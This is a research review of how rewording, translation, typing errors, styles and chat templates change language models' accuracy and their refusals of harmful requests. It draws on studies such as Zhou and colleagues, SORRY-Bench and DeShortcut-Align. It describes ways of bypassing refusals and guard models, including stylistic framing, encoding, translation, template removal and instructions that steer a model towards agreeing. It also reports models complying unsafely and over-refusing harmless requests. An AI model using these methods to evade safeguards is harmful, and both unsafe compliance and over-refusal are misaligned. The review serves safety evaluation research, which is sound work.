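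Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that a second judge, GPT-5, also approved. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from its most common result across paraphrases fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Bad paraphrases therefore probably caused a good part of the stronger models' instability, but the small model's instability looks real.

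### Typing errors

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) altered letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell further as errors increased. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6% with mistyped letters and 8.9% with missing ones. Results were less regular on other benchmarks, with no clear pattern on GPQA. Gemma-2-2B scored slightly above its baseline on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

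These are changes in average accuracy, so the share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong must be at least as large. The largest falls are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because a question with half its words misspelled is harder to read than most of what users type.

### Do larger models and reasoning help?

Rewording changes larger models' results less often, but mostly because these models are more accurate. Between the 0.6-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the share of GSM8K questions on which the original result differed from the most common result fell from 17.7% to 4.1%. When a model gets nearly every question right, its results have little room to differ. If each model had kept its accuracy but had got a random set of questions right each time, the two results would have differed on about 47% of questions for the small model and 12.5% for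 the large one. The observed rates are 37% and 33% of those figures, so by this measure the large model was only slightly more stable.

More accurate models are not always more stable. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, higher accuracy tended to go with lower consistency (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models it tended to go with higher consistency (0.79). A weak model can be consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. On one of the two medical datasets, the most accurate model, at 72%, was the least stable, and a model with only 29% accuracy was the most stable. Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between model size and resistance to typing errors.

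Reasoning before answering makes models less sensitive to rewording on some tasks. Faghih and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with and without a long chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, reasoning raised the share of questions that the smallest model got right under every wording from 22% to 46%, but raised the largest model's share only from 68% to 71%. On SimpleQA, reasoning made four of the six models less stable. The 32-billion-parameter model's result changed with the wording on 20.5% of questions with reasoning and 15.0% without. The runs with reasoning covered fewer questions, so these comparisons are rough, but it makes sense that reasoning would help more with a calculation than with recalling a fact the model has only partly learned. Lunardi and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, but consistency fell by about 7%.

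None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The most capable models they included, such as GPT-4.1, date from 2025. Newer models would probably change their answers less often when school mathematics questions are reworded, because they make fewer mistakes on them, but they might be no more stable on questions near the limit of their ability.

### Memorised test questions

Accuracy can fall after rewording because a model has memorised the original questions, rather than because it is fragile. Popular benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may appear in training data. A model that has memorised a question can answer it correctly without being able to work it out, and a paraphrase removes that advantage. In that case, the original score was too high, and the score on the paraphrased questions is the better measure of capability.

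It is hard to tell how much of the observed fall comes from memorisation. Navarro Carranza suggested it as a possible cause but did not check whether the ARC questions were in the models' training data. Lunardi and colleagues tested whether more models did better on the original wording of older benchmarks, reasoning that models have had more chances to memorise them. Slightly more did, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. The test had little chance of finding an effect because it compared only six benchmarks, all released between 2017 and 2020, and even the newest had been public for years before developers trained most of the models.

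Faghih and colleagues offer evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Paraphrasing also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which would almost never happen if memorisation were the only cause. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the most common result across paraphrases was wrong on about 1.8% of questions that the model had originally got right, and right on about 1.3% that it had originally got wrong. The two figures are close, which suggests that most of these changes reflect general instability. Memorisation or faulty paraphrases could still account for some of the answers that became wrong.

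Memorised questions could distort a comparison with safety by making capability look more sensitive to rewording than it would be on new questions. Safety scores could have the same problem if developers trained a model to refuse the exact requests in a published test. Using new questions and new requests would avoid it.

### What would count as an unusual flip rate

The capability results give a rough standard for judging safety results, provided that both use the same measure.

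| What counts as a change | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two random wordings give different results, all models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K | 2–23% | Faghih and colleagues |
| The same, for models with over 90% accuracy on the original GSM8K questions | 7–12% | Faghih and colleagues |
| One rewording changes the answer to a medical question | 7–17% | Alkaeed and colleagues |
| Six wordings of a question get more than one answer | 15–30% | Lunardi and colleagues |
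| Correctness differs between the original and up to ten rewordings | 15–37% | Alkaeed and colleagues |
| Correctness differs across 12 versions of the instructions | 12–48% | Hua and colleagues |

The second row is the closest match for many safety tests, because models often start with high scores on plainly harmful requests. If a model handles over 90% of requests correctly in their original wording, a flip rate above about 12% after a single rewording would be unusual. For a model that starts with a middling score, the threshold is nearer 23%. If a study tries six to twelve wordings and counts any change as a flip, the rate would have to exceed roughly 37% to be unusual, or nearly half when the items are very difficult. The thresholds for strong models are probably too high, because they are based on faulty paraphrases of GSM8K questions. A safety result slightly below them could still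 be unusual if the rewordings were checked more carefully.

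## How much refusal changes when a request is reworded

Rewording harmful requests has little effect on how often models help with them on average, but a larger effect on which ones they help with. The most careful evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who gave five models 370 harmful requests, each worded in five ways. On average, the models complied unsafely with 12.4% of the requests in the canonical wording and with between 7.9% and 12.5% in each of the four rewordings. However, each model handled 5% to 13% of the requests safely in the canonical wording but unsafely in at least one rewording.

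### Five forms of the same request

The requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections, and covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. The four rewordings were a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Only the paraphrase is ordinary rewording in English, so the study tests a wider range of changes than most studies of accuracy.

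Earlier studies often asked the model under test to reword the requests, so their results depended on its skill at rewording as well as its safety. Zhou and colleagues prepared all the rewordings in advance and sent the same ones to every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer made none of the tested models, judged the replies. On a sample of 185 replies, its labels for unsafe compliance agreed closely with a human annotator's (kappa 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.92 for English replies, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed ones, so the judge was slightly less reliable outside English.

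The table gives the results as percentages. The last column covers a separate set of 250 harmless requests.

| Model | Unsafe, canonical wording | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe in any of the five forms | Unsafe only after rewording | Harmless requests refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
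| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

No single form of request was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's results on the canonical requests with its results under each rewording, which made 20 comparisons. Six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with Chinese translations, where the outcome changed from safe to unsafe for 24 requests and from unsafe to safe for 2. The tests could easily have missed small effects, because the outcome changed for only 26 requests in a typical comparison.

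The union rate, the share of requests that fail in at least one form, was higher than the failure rate for the worst single form in all five models. The gap ranged from 3.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to 12.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some requests failed in other forms but not in the worst one. Testing a single form found on average 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and testing three found 85%. Searching through many wordings for one that works finds far more failures than trying a few chosen at random.

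### Could something other than wording explain the failures?

Random variation probably explains little of the result for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the two models for which Zhou and colleagues measured a noise floor of zero. The reruns also limit how much random errors by the judge could explain, because its labels did not change even though DeepSeek-V3 worded 98% of its repeated replies differently. The noise floor is unknown for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. All the tests used a temperature of zero, so a product with more random settings would add further variation.

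Rewordings that changed the intent of a request don't explain much either. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the original intent, compared with 82% of the indirect questions. Excluding the versions that changed the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and left the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 unchanged. The indirect questions may have seemed safer than the other forms partly because some of them turned a harmful request into an abstract one.

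The choice of rewordings is a bigger limitation. Three of the four relied on the same machine-translation tools, and the results do not show how many failures ordinary English paraphrases would produce. The fourth, indirect questions, did not use translation and by itself added 1.1 to 4.6 points of new failures in the three models for which the study gives figures.

### Comparison with changes in accuracy

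A typical rewording changed the safety outcome about as often as it changed a strong model's result on school mathematics questions in the accuracy studies, or slightly less often. The typical 26 changed outcomes amount to a flip rate of 7%, and the 20 comparisons ranged from about 2% to 17%. For strong models on the mathematics questions, the range was 7% to 12%. The safety tests started from similar scores, since the five models handled between 81% and 95% of the canonical requests safely.

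Failures also seem to overlap by a similar amount. The ratio ln G / ln A is higher when failures overlap less. In Zhou and colleagues' results, it ranges from 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 averaged about 90% on both mathematics tests used by Faghih and colleagues, and its ratio is 1.7 on MATH-500 and 3.3 on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the GSM8K questions had more wordings, some of them faulty.

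Refusal changed more often than unsafe compliance did. The two GPT models refused 15% to 18% of harmful requests in some forms but not in others. The share was 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These shares are within the 15% to 37% range for medical questions, except Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which is slightly above it.

Models often gave no harmful help even when they did not refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the canonical requests and 58.6% of the Chinese translations, but its rate of unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. Many of its replies to the translations must therefore have neither refused nor given harmful help. The study capped replies at 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they reached harmful detail. A study that counted every missing refusal as a failure would have concluded that translation made this model more dangerous,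 even though its measured rate of unsafe compliance fell.

### Harmless requests

In the benign control, the five models tested by Zhou and colleagues newly refused 6% to 18% of the harmless requests after rewording. This range overlaps with the 5% to 13% of harmful requests for which the models' responses became unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 changed more on harmless requests than on harmful ones.

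This suggests a general instability, but the two sets of requests are not closely matched. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that look risky, so they are probably closer than plainly harmful requests to the point where a model starts refusing. The study gives no noise floor for the harmless set. Both figures count only changes for the worse, in any of four rewordings, so both would be above zero even if rewording changed outcomes at random.

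In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) report a much larger change. They asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes, financial advisers and restaurants in American cities. They tested nine phrasings of each question on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model never refused when asked for a list of well-regarded options, but when asked which doctor or nursing home it would choose for a family member or trust most, it refused 64% to 84% of the time.

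These phrasings may not ask for the same thing, since a personal endorsement is a stronger commitment than a list. Some of the refusals may also have been admissions of ignorance, because the scoring counted phrases such as "I don't have access" as refusals. Such an admission would often have been the better reply, because only 4% of the doctors gpt-oss-120b named matched a clinician in the right city, and Ibrahim and Zaki found that even those matches were coincidences of name. The phrasing that the model never refused led it to invent doctors. A proprietary model tested on five of the phrasings seldom refused, so the large swing in refusals may be specific to the open model.

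*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* examines over-refusal using about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 harmless requests in up to five ways. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. The study also gives each refused prompt a confusion score, which is meant to measure how far the refusal contradicts the model's acceptance of similar prompts. The two models differ widely on this measure, with confusion rates of 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen.

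The score compares a refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. For each pair, it is calculated as

0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Token drift measures how far apart the tokens of the two prompts are in the model's internal representation. Probability shift measures how differently the model predicts those tokens, and perplexity contrast measures the difference in how well it predicts each prompt as a whole. A prompt's confusion index is the average over the five pairs, and the confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

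A high score on this measure is weak evidence that the model treated near-identical prompts differently, because all three components rise as the two prompts become less alike to the model. The cutoff of 0.75 also turns a modest difference between models into a hundredfold one. It lies just above Mistral's average index of 0.737 and well above Qwen's 0.670, and the standard deviation within each model was only 0.03 to 0.04. The study also detected refusals by keywords such as "sorry" and "can't", which can miss a polite deflection. A more direct measure would be the share of requests that a model accepts in some wordings and refuses in others.

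One comparison in the same study is easier to interpret. Mistral 7B was given paraphrases that kept the original's meaning but shared few of its words. It refused 9.8% of those that automatic filters rated as risky and 6.4% of those rated as low-risk. We would expect this if the model relied on risky-looking language, but the percentages represent only about 18 and 11 refusals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

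### Requests near the boundary

Models' behaviour can vary more when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 such requests, each in five wordings. A good reply to these requests usually gives limited help, so the study scored replies for safety rather than refusal. On average, all five replies were safe for 53.2% of requests, all five were unsafe for 21.4%, and the replies were mixed for 25.4%. Of the requests that got at least one safe reply, about a third also got an unsafe one.

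A mixed rate of 25% is in the middle of the range for accuracy, even though these requests were chosen to be ambiguous. Some of that 25% is likely to be noise, because the models that Uppaal and colleagues reached through an online service ran at their default temperature, and they report no noise floor. The judge was also less reliable on these requests than on plainly malicious ones. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 for the ambiguous requests and 0.21 for the malicious ones. A single human annotator differed from the others by 0.56 on the ambiguous requests.

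The safe replies also varied in how useful they were. Uppaal and colleagues scored usefulness from 0 to 1 and gave every unsafe reply a zero. Across the wordings of a request, GPT-5.4's score varied by 0.27 on average, but by only 0.08 among its safe replies. Most of its variation therefore came from switching between safe and unsafe replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by 0.32 overall and 0.23 among its safe replies. A user who reworded a question could therefore get noticeably more or less help even if every reply was safe.

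Some of these failures occurred even though the model could recognise the risk. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe detail when answering normally. Other models more often chose an unrestricted answer. Rewording could therefore affect whether a model recognises a risk, or whether it acts on a risk it recognises.

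In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took 65 requests that GPT-4o had already refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had already refused, wrote 25 variants of each, and coded the models' replies by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Yet GPT-4o gave at least partial help with one or more variants of 27.7% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

The 30% figure is much higher than the 5% figure mostly because it counts every request that had at least one lapse across its 25 variants. If lapses had occurred independently at the overall rate, 67% of GPT-4o's requests and 74% of GPT-4.1's would have had at least one. The observed shares are less than half as large, so the lapses were concentrated in a minority of requests. GPT-4o's 71 lapses came from 18 requests, about four each, and it refused every variant of the other 47.

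The content requested also mattered more than the type of rewording. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of variants that asked for text connected with ransomware, 9% of those that asked for code to record keystrokes, and none of those that asked for other malicious code. For GPT-4o, the rates were 16%, 7% and 0%. The type of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect in both models. This pattern is consistent with some requests being borderline.

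Heverin's study probably overstates the effect of wording alone. Some variants changed the amount of detail requested, and others asked only for a general description, so a different reply could be reasonable. The study also included only requests that were refused in their original wording, and Heverin did not rerun that wording to correct for the selection.

### Bigger changes of style

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) noted that safety tests tended to use one kind of phrasing. Every harmful prompt in AdvBench, for example, is a command rather than a question. The researchers assembled 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and rewrote each in 20 ways, producing 8,800 more prompts. The variations included questions, slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments, encoded text and other languages. Across more than 50 models, compliance differed significantly between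 variations.

Only some of these changes are rewordings in the sense used here. Phrasing a request as a question or misspelling it leaves the request the same. Adding a persuasive argument introduces new content that might reasonably affect the reply, and encoding the text means the model has to decode it before it can respond to the request.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 17 model configurations with the same 20 variations. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complied with 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the style that worked best against it. VibeThinker-3B, a small open model trained for reasoning, complied with 58.8% in the style that worked best against it.

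Larger models in the Qwen3 family were safer on requests in ordinary wording, but almost as vulnerable as smaller ones to the worst style. With reasoning turned off, the unsafe rate on ordinary requests fell from 47.1% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 18.3% in the one with 8 billion, but compliance in the worst style was between 92.6% and 95.3% at every size tested. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate on ordinary requests by 1.7 to 9.1 points, and raised compliance in the worst style to between 97.9% and 99.1%. The ordinary and worst-style figures come from different judges, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the choice of judge is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

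These numbers differ greatly from those of Zhou and colleagues, whose worst single form raised unsafe compliance by at most 5.9 points. The models and the changes to the requests both differ. Zhou and colleagues tested large commercial models and DeepSeek-V3, while the extreme results come from models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Latif and colleagues also report maxima over 20 styles, including persuasion and encoding, which are of little use for estimating how much refusal changes when two people phrase the same request differently. They caution that these maxima are not rates to expect in ordinary use.

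A model that cannot decode an encoded request will not give harmful help, but it has not refused either. Latif and colleagues note that a low compliance rate on encoded prompts therefore does not show that safety training has worked. A more capable model might decode the same prompt and comply. Its safety behaviour would then seem worse, though only its capability had improved. A fair test would first check whether the model understands a harmless prompt encoded in the same way.

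VibeThinker-3B has a similar problem with missing answers. On the 1,200 prompts of AILuminate, another safety benchmark, it produced a final answer only 63.8% of the time. Of the answers it gave, 18.3% were unsafe, but this rate would fall to 11.7% if missing answers counted as safe. Counting them that way would make a model look safer if a rewording caused it to run out of space more often.

### Guard models

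Many products also use a guard model, a separate model that checks requests, replies or actions and can block them. Some of these models hardly change their decisions when a request is reworded. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, using 1,220 labelled actions that arose from 58 user instructions. They reworded only the instruction and kept the proposed action and everything the agent had done so far the same.

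The researchers compared six English rewordings, including typing errors and a paraphrase written by a person, with a placebo that changed only the spacing. The rewordings changed the verdict of each general-purpose guard at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. Two of the four guards built specifically for agents exceeded that, at 1.8 and 3.5 points.

The guard gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo, which altered only the spacing, and between 12.4% and 14.9% under the six rewordings. Nearly all of its changes were noise, but without the placebo it would have looked like the guard most sensitive to wording.

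Translating the instruction had a larger effect than rewording it in English. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the flip rate under translation exceeded the placebo rate by an average of 1.5 points for French and 4.4 points for Amharic. The increase was concentrated in a few instructions. One Turkish translation raised the share of associated actions that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. If the models tested by Zhou and colleagues respond in the same way, the Chinese and mixed-language forms used in that study may have produced more failures than English paraphrases would have.

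The guards' stability is only limited evidence that safety behaviour in general is stable, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's instruction, while the guards were judging the agent's actions. The best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when they removed the instruction altogether. It was relying entirely on the agent's actions and their results, so rewording the instruction could not have affected it. A chat model deciding whether to answer a harmful request has to rely on the request itself.

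Guards are much less stable when the rewording changes the text they judge. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guards that classify a chat model's replies as safe or unsafe. They paraphrased each reply several times and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. The average rate ranged from 28% to 51% across the guards.

That average is misleading about ordinary use because Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original replies into three groups by how safe the guard rated them, then weighted the groups equally. In every model, fewer than 1% of the replies confidently rated as safe changed label when reworded, compared with 36% to 75% of those confidently rated as unsafe. If most replies in a product are clearly safe, far fewer than 28% of labels will change overall. But a guard that changes its label for more than a third of the replies it confidently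 rated as unsafe has a serious weakness.

Some of these changes reflect poor paraphrases. A model with 4 billion parameters both wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning. In one published example, an instruction to let nobody in became an instruction to prevent unauthorised access, which would still allow authorised people in. The guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, and the change in meaning could justify at least part of that rise.

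Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent. They calculated one target score for each set of paraphrases, without human labels, and trained the guard to give every version that score. Using the average as the target made the guards more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed their scores towards "safe". A more cautious target, which moved away from the average when a few paraphrases had unusually high or low scores, reduced the average flip rate to between 7% and 25%. Accuracy on a separate test rose for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth.

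The gains carried over only partly to styles that the guards had not seen in training, such as legal language and imitation Shakespeare. Flips became less common among replies that the guards had confidently rated as unsafe, but in three of the six guards they became more common among replies confidently rated as safe. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, the flip rate among those safe-rated replies rose from 19% to 27%. The training therefore made the guards somewhat more consistent in general, but style still affected their ratings.

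The same weakness could affect the judges in studies of refusal. In one example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to an apologetic refusal and 0.41 to a refusal that mentioned unsafe conversations. With a cutoff of 0.5, the second refusal would count as unsafe.

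## Formatting, style and chat templates

Changing the layout of a harmful request without changing its words often makes models more likely to help with it. So does adding a stylistic instruction, such as asking for the answer as a list. Few studies check whether the same changes also make models worse at ordinary tasks. In the study that measures both effects most directly, accuracy also fell, though probably by less than safety did.

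### Adding a style to a request

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, divide harmful requests into a style pattern, such as "create a list of", and the harmful content that follows. They took requests from seven public safety tests, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. GPT-4o cut each request to its harmful core, using only words from the original, and a second program checked the result. The researchers then tested 36 models from seven families on the 2,134 pairs of original and shortened requests.

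For 32 of the 36 models, unsafe compliance was higher with the style pattern than without it. Mistral models showed the largest rises, while Gemma and Llama models showed small rises or even falls. Two other judge models gave similar results. Published tests already use the version with the style pattern, so the finding means that models refuse the shortened requests more often, not that those tests miss failures.

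The shortened requests differ from the originals in more than style. Some lost a demand for detail or a condition about the materials available, and many became bare phrases that do not ask for anything specific. A model may answer a bare phrase with a warning or a definition simply because the request is unclear, which could account for part of the difference in results.

A smaller test by Xiao and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They selected 50 harmful cores by hand and put each into the same six styles. On average across the 36 models, unsafe compliance rose by 1.5 percentage points for a list, 3.5 for a code function, 5.1 for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. The Shakespearean style raised it in 31 models, but the legal style in only 16. The list, which is the closest to a pure change of format, had the smallest effect.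 A poem or a news story is a different product from a set of instructions, so a model that replies differently is not always being inconsistent.

The researchers also found that the rise tended to be larger in models that drew more strongly on the style pattern than on the harmful content, as measured by attention (a rank correlation of 0.46). Longer and more complex style patterns had slightly larger effects, while a model's size and release date made no clear difference. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the style patterns that led to unsafe compliance shared more word pairs with the harmless instructions used in post-training. The models may therefore have learned to associate those styles with requests they should help with.

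Xiao and colleagues' comparison of 36 models cannot show whether style affects safety more than capability, because they did not measure accuracy on ordinary questions written in the same styles.

### Training in one style

Xiao and colleagues tested whether such associations come from training by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, written either as requests for lists, as requests for poems or in other ways. They then gave it the harmful requests in each style. The model complied with more of them after every version of this training, and the increase was largest when the requests used the style of the training data. Mixing in instructions without that style reduced the effect.

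After training on requests for lists, the model also became less safe when a harmful request asked for a list in different words. Its safety fell much less when a harmful request shared only the opening word of the training instructions. The cue was therefore the kind of answer requested, which is less superficial than a particular phrase but still unrelated to whether the request is harmful.

The proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds to the training data a few refusals of harmful requests, written in the same style as the rest. The table shows how unsafe compliance changed, in percentage points, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and tested it on harmful requests in that style.

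| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | 50 safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Safety examples in their original styles were enough for lists and code but not for poems, so their effect only partly carried over to new styles. Safety examples that matched the style worked in all six styles and had little effect on how well the model wrote in them.

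These experiments roughly measured capability by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to harmless instructions over GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on one style improved the answers in that style and generally made them worse in others. Helpfulness therefore also came to depend on the training style, although a preference score is weak evidence of whether the answers were correct.

### Instructions about the reply

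A prompt can also tell the model how to answer. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) added and removed parts of a prompt for seven open models with no more than 8 billion parameters. One part asked the model to be cautious and harmless. Another, which they call an instruction template, told it how to begin its reply. This template is unrelated to a chat template, and it changes more than the layout because it steers the model towards agreeing.

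Measured safety depended on the prompt in models from all three kinds of post-training tested: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In tests that also encoded the harmful request, the instruction about how to begin raised unsafe compliance from 0% to 96% in a fine-tuned Zephyr model, from under 1% to 12% in its DPO version, and from 0% to 1.5% in Llama 3, which had reinforcement learning. With a different disguise, the same instruction lowered unsafe compliance in the DPO model from 33% to 19%. Removing the request for caution changed the rate for encoded requests by at most 9 percentage points.

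The three training methods are hard to compare on this evidence. The DPO version of Zephyr is the fine-tuned version with an extra stage of training, and both models trained with reinforcement learning came from Meta, which used its own data. Most of the tests also included a deliberate attack, and Machado and colleagues did not measure capability.

*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports that models refuse less often when a harmful request takes the form of a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 was highly robust on questions written by people, but it answered unsafely 82.7% of the time on one set of machine-written questions in Chinese. A multiple-choice question may offer only unsafe options, so the layout can remove the normal way of refusing.

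### How a chat template could become a trigger

Chat templates separate formatting from wording more cleanly, because software can change the markers around a message without changing the message. There is also reason to expect safety behaviour to depend on these markers.

Developers normally wrap every post-training example in the model's own chat template, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests between particular markers and rarely sees such requests without them. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the refusal, and nothing in the data indicates that the markers are irrelevant. The model can therefore learn to refuse when a request looks harmful and the markers are present. The markers alone are not enough, because harmless requests also appear between them and receive help. Without the markers, the model may also continue the text, as a base model would.

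Arithmetic, by contrast, appears in many layouts during pretraining, so no single layout predicts the right answer. If this account is correct, changing the template should damage refusal more than it damages arithmetic. It should also damage any skill the model learned only inside the template, even one unrelated to safety.

One experiment in *When Choices Become Risks* shows that a model can learn to treat a question's layout as a cue to refuse. A model trained to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, with no harmless ones for contrast, also refused many harmless questions in the same format.

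There is also evidence from inside the models. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that many models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the part of the template between the request and the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signals of harm are easy to detect at the markers that open the assistant's turn in several model families. These signals alone do not show that refusal depends on the markers, because a model may also gather other information there before it starts to write.

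### Removing the template

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), Lin, Brown and colleagues found that adding one character to the end of the chat template made most of the eight small open models they tested much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the trigger explanation more directly by removing the template before and after safety training. They trained three reasoning models with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely with and without the template, averaged over three sets of requests.

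| Model | Before safety training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 46.4 / 45.2 | 90.2 / 77.4 | 99.9 / 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 60.9 / 62.2 | 95.4 / 87.8 | 99.5 / 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 / 57.0 | 94.8 / 79.0 | 99.6 / 86.1 |

In the two DeepSeek models, the template made almost no difference on average before safety training and a difference of 7 to 13 points afterwards. Qwen3-4B started with a gap of 14 points, probably because its developer had already given it some safety training, and the gap changed little.

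The template strengthens the safety behaviour, but most of the improvement from training remains without it. Fine-tuning improved the 7B model by 44 points with the template and by 32 points without it. Across all three models and both training methods, the improvement without the template was between two thirds and all of the improvement with it.

The averages also combine ordinary requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. One of the three sets, WildChat, contains harmful requests that real users sent to chatbots. Before safety training, the two DeepSeek models were already 7 and 12 points less safe on these requests without the template, and fine-tuning widened the gaps only to 10 and 13 points. Most of the increase in these two models' averages came from jailbreaks. For Qwen3-4B, however, the gap on real users' requests grew from 9 to 25 points.

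Liu and colleagues also followed a model during reinforcement learning. Its dependence on the template grew over roughly the first 40 steps. The dependence then shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that the model had begun to rely on alarming words. After about 100 steps, it was earning nearly the full reward and learned little more. The training method compares each reply with others to the same request, using the advantage

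A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is the reward for reply i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every reply earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. A model that refuses for poor reasons then gets no signal to find better ones.

The remedy trains the model to give the same safe reply when the template is missing, and also trains it on harmless requests that contain alarming words. In the fine-tuned 7B model, the consistency training alone cut the template gap from 12.8 to 4.8 points but left over-refusal at 48%. The harmless requests alone cut over-refusal from 49% to 28% but left the gap at 14 points. The model's dependence on layout and its dependence on vocabulary therefore seem to be separate problems. Liu and colleagues also report accuracy in mathematics and programming, but they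 removed the template only from the harmful requests, so their results do not show how much accuracy depends on the template.

### Safety and accuracy under the same templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured both safety and capability in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat under five templates, using 400 direct harmful requests and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table shows the results before any further training. The Alpaca wording is a standard introduction that some developers put before an instruction. A reply counts as unsafe compliance only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harm ratings.

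| Template | GSM8K accuracy | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, without chat markers | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| Minimal, with chat markers | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Alpaca wording, without chat markers | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Alpaca wording, with chat markers | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Chat markers and a safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |

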